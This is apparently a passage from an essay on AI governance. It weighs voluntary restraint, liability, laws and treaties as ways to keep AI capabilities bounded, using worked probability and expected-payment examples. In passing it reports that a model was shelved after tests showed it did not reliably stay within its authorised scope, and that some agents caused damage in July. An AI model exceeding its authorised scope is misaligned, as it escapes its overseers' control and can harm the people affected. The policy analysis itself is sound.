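In a comment on the proposal, Skade objected that bounded systems will not make the world safe if someone else builds an unbounded one. He argued that a world reasonable enough to stop once it had useful bounded systems would not be rushing ahead now with so little understanding of AI. He added that persuading the leading companies would not be enough, because many others will eventually be able to build powerful AI. He therefore thinks a limited AI should aim to do something that changes the situation for everyone.

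Bagiński and Shovelain's side replied that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are available and widely used, so it may be possible to change that view, though they did not claim this would be easy.

A calculation shows how demanding voluntary restraint is. Suppose ten developers could build an unbounded system, and each has a 95% chance of staying within the bounds in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for one year and about 8% for five years. The decisions would not actually be independent. Seeing the others hold back might reassure each developer, but one defection could persuade the rest to follow.

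Useful bounded systems would improve these odds by making an unbounded one less attractive. A government that can already get new medicines and cheap energy from bounded systems gains less by risking an unbounded one. This is unlikely to deter anyone who wants AI to gain power over others. Karnofsky considered this case in 2012 and concluded that people would need security measures to stop anyone from launching an unsafe agent. A commenter thought he was relying on "a mere gentleman's agreement", and expected that any student would one day be able to afford the necessary computing power.

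### Voluntary limits in 2026

Developers did not make their own promises stricter in 2026. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, and even that pledge had limited only the pace, since development could resume at any level of capability once adequate safeguards were in place.

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI gave up revenue, so a company can sometimes accept a significant cost for safety. But OpenAI was responding to the model's behaviour, and shelving a release does not lower a model's capabilities. OpenAI could also still release the model, and a competitor's next release would give it a reason to do so.

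Of the voluntary measures described so far, only Anthropic's decision not to train some models on cyber tasks targeted a particular capability. Anthropic set no maximum level for that capability and continued to sell other models that had more of it.

### Liability, law and treaties

Liability could make dangerous systems less profitable. The liability that Aguirre proposes for systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence would give a company a reason to weaken at least one of the three. The difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it owns. If a system has a yearly chance *p* of causing damage *D*, and its maker has assets *W*, then

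expected harm = *p* × *D*, but expected payment = *p* × min(*D*, *W*).

Suppose a system has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, and the company building it is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company expects to pay only $500 million because it can't lose more than it is worth. It would still build the system for an extra profit of $2 billion. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate accidents, but no insurer could cover the largest ones. Liability also requires establishing whose system did the damage, which took OpenAI nine days in July even though the agents were its own.

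A law could limit capabilities before any damage occurs. Bagiński and Shovelain suggest requiring anyone who uses AI in a high-risk domain to specify the system's capability limits, its safety measures, the boundaries of its domain and how its makers keep it within them. Of the measures considered here, this comes closest to a legal form of Bounded AI. But because the requirement applies only to use in high-risk domains, a company could still develop an unbounded model for its own research, so the law would have to cover internal use as well.

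Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would cover internal use and training. It would bound capabilities if regulators blocked every system above a stated level. If they instead approved each system once its safeguards seemed good enough, the law would mainly slow developers down. Keep the Future Human also calls for strong restrictions on releasing powerful models for anyone to download and modify, similar to those on details of nuclear technology. Without such restrictions, users could remove any protections the law required.

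National laws don't resolve competition between countries. Under MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and research leading towards superintelligence, and relies on tracking AI chips to check compliance. Like Aguirre's compute caps, a limit on training holds back all capabilities together and doesn't set a separate bound for each.

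| Measure | What it limits | Capability or pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's former pledge | Development without adequate safeguards | Pace |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The release of one model | Pace |
| Amodei's proposed law | Training, internal use and release that regulators consider too risky | Either, depending on the standard |
| Aguirre's liability | The profit from combining three strong properties | Capability, through its price |
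| Bagiński and Shovelain's specification | Particular abilities in high-risk uses | Capability |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The scale of training and some research | Overall capability, but not its profile |

A treaty and a specification would support each other. If there were only a specification, a company in a country that didn't require it could build a much stronger general model and take the market. A treaty would hold every developer to the same ceiling, but without a specification, a system below that ceiling could still combine strong chemistry skills with dangerous persuasion. With both, a developer who left persuasion out of a chemistry assistant would at least know that no competitor could legally release an assistant with no limits.
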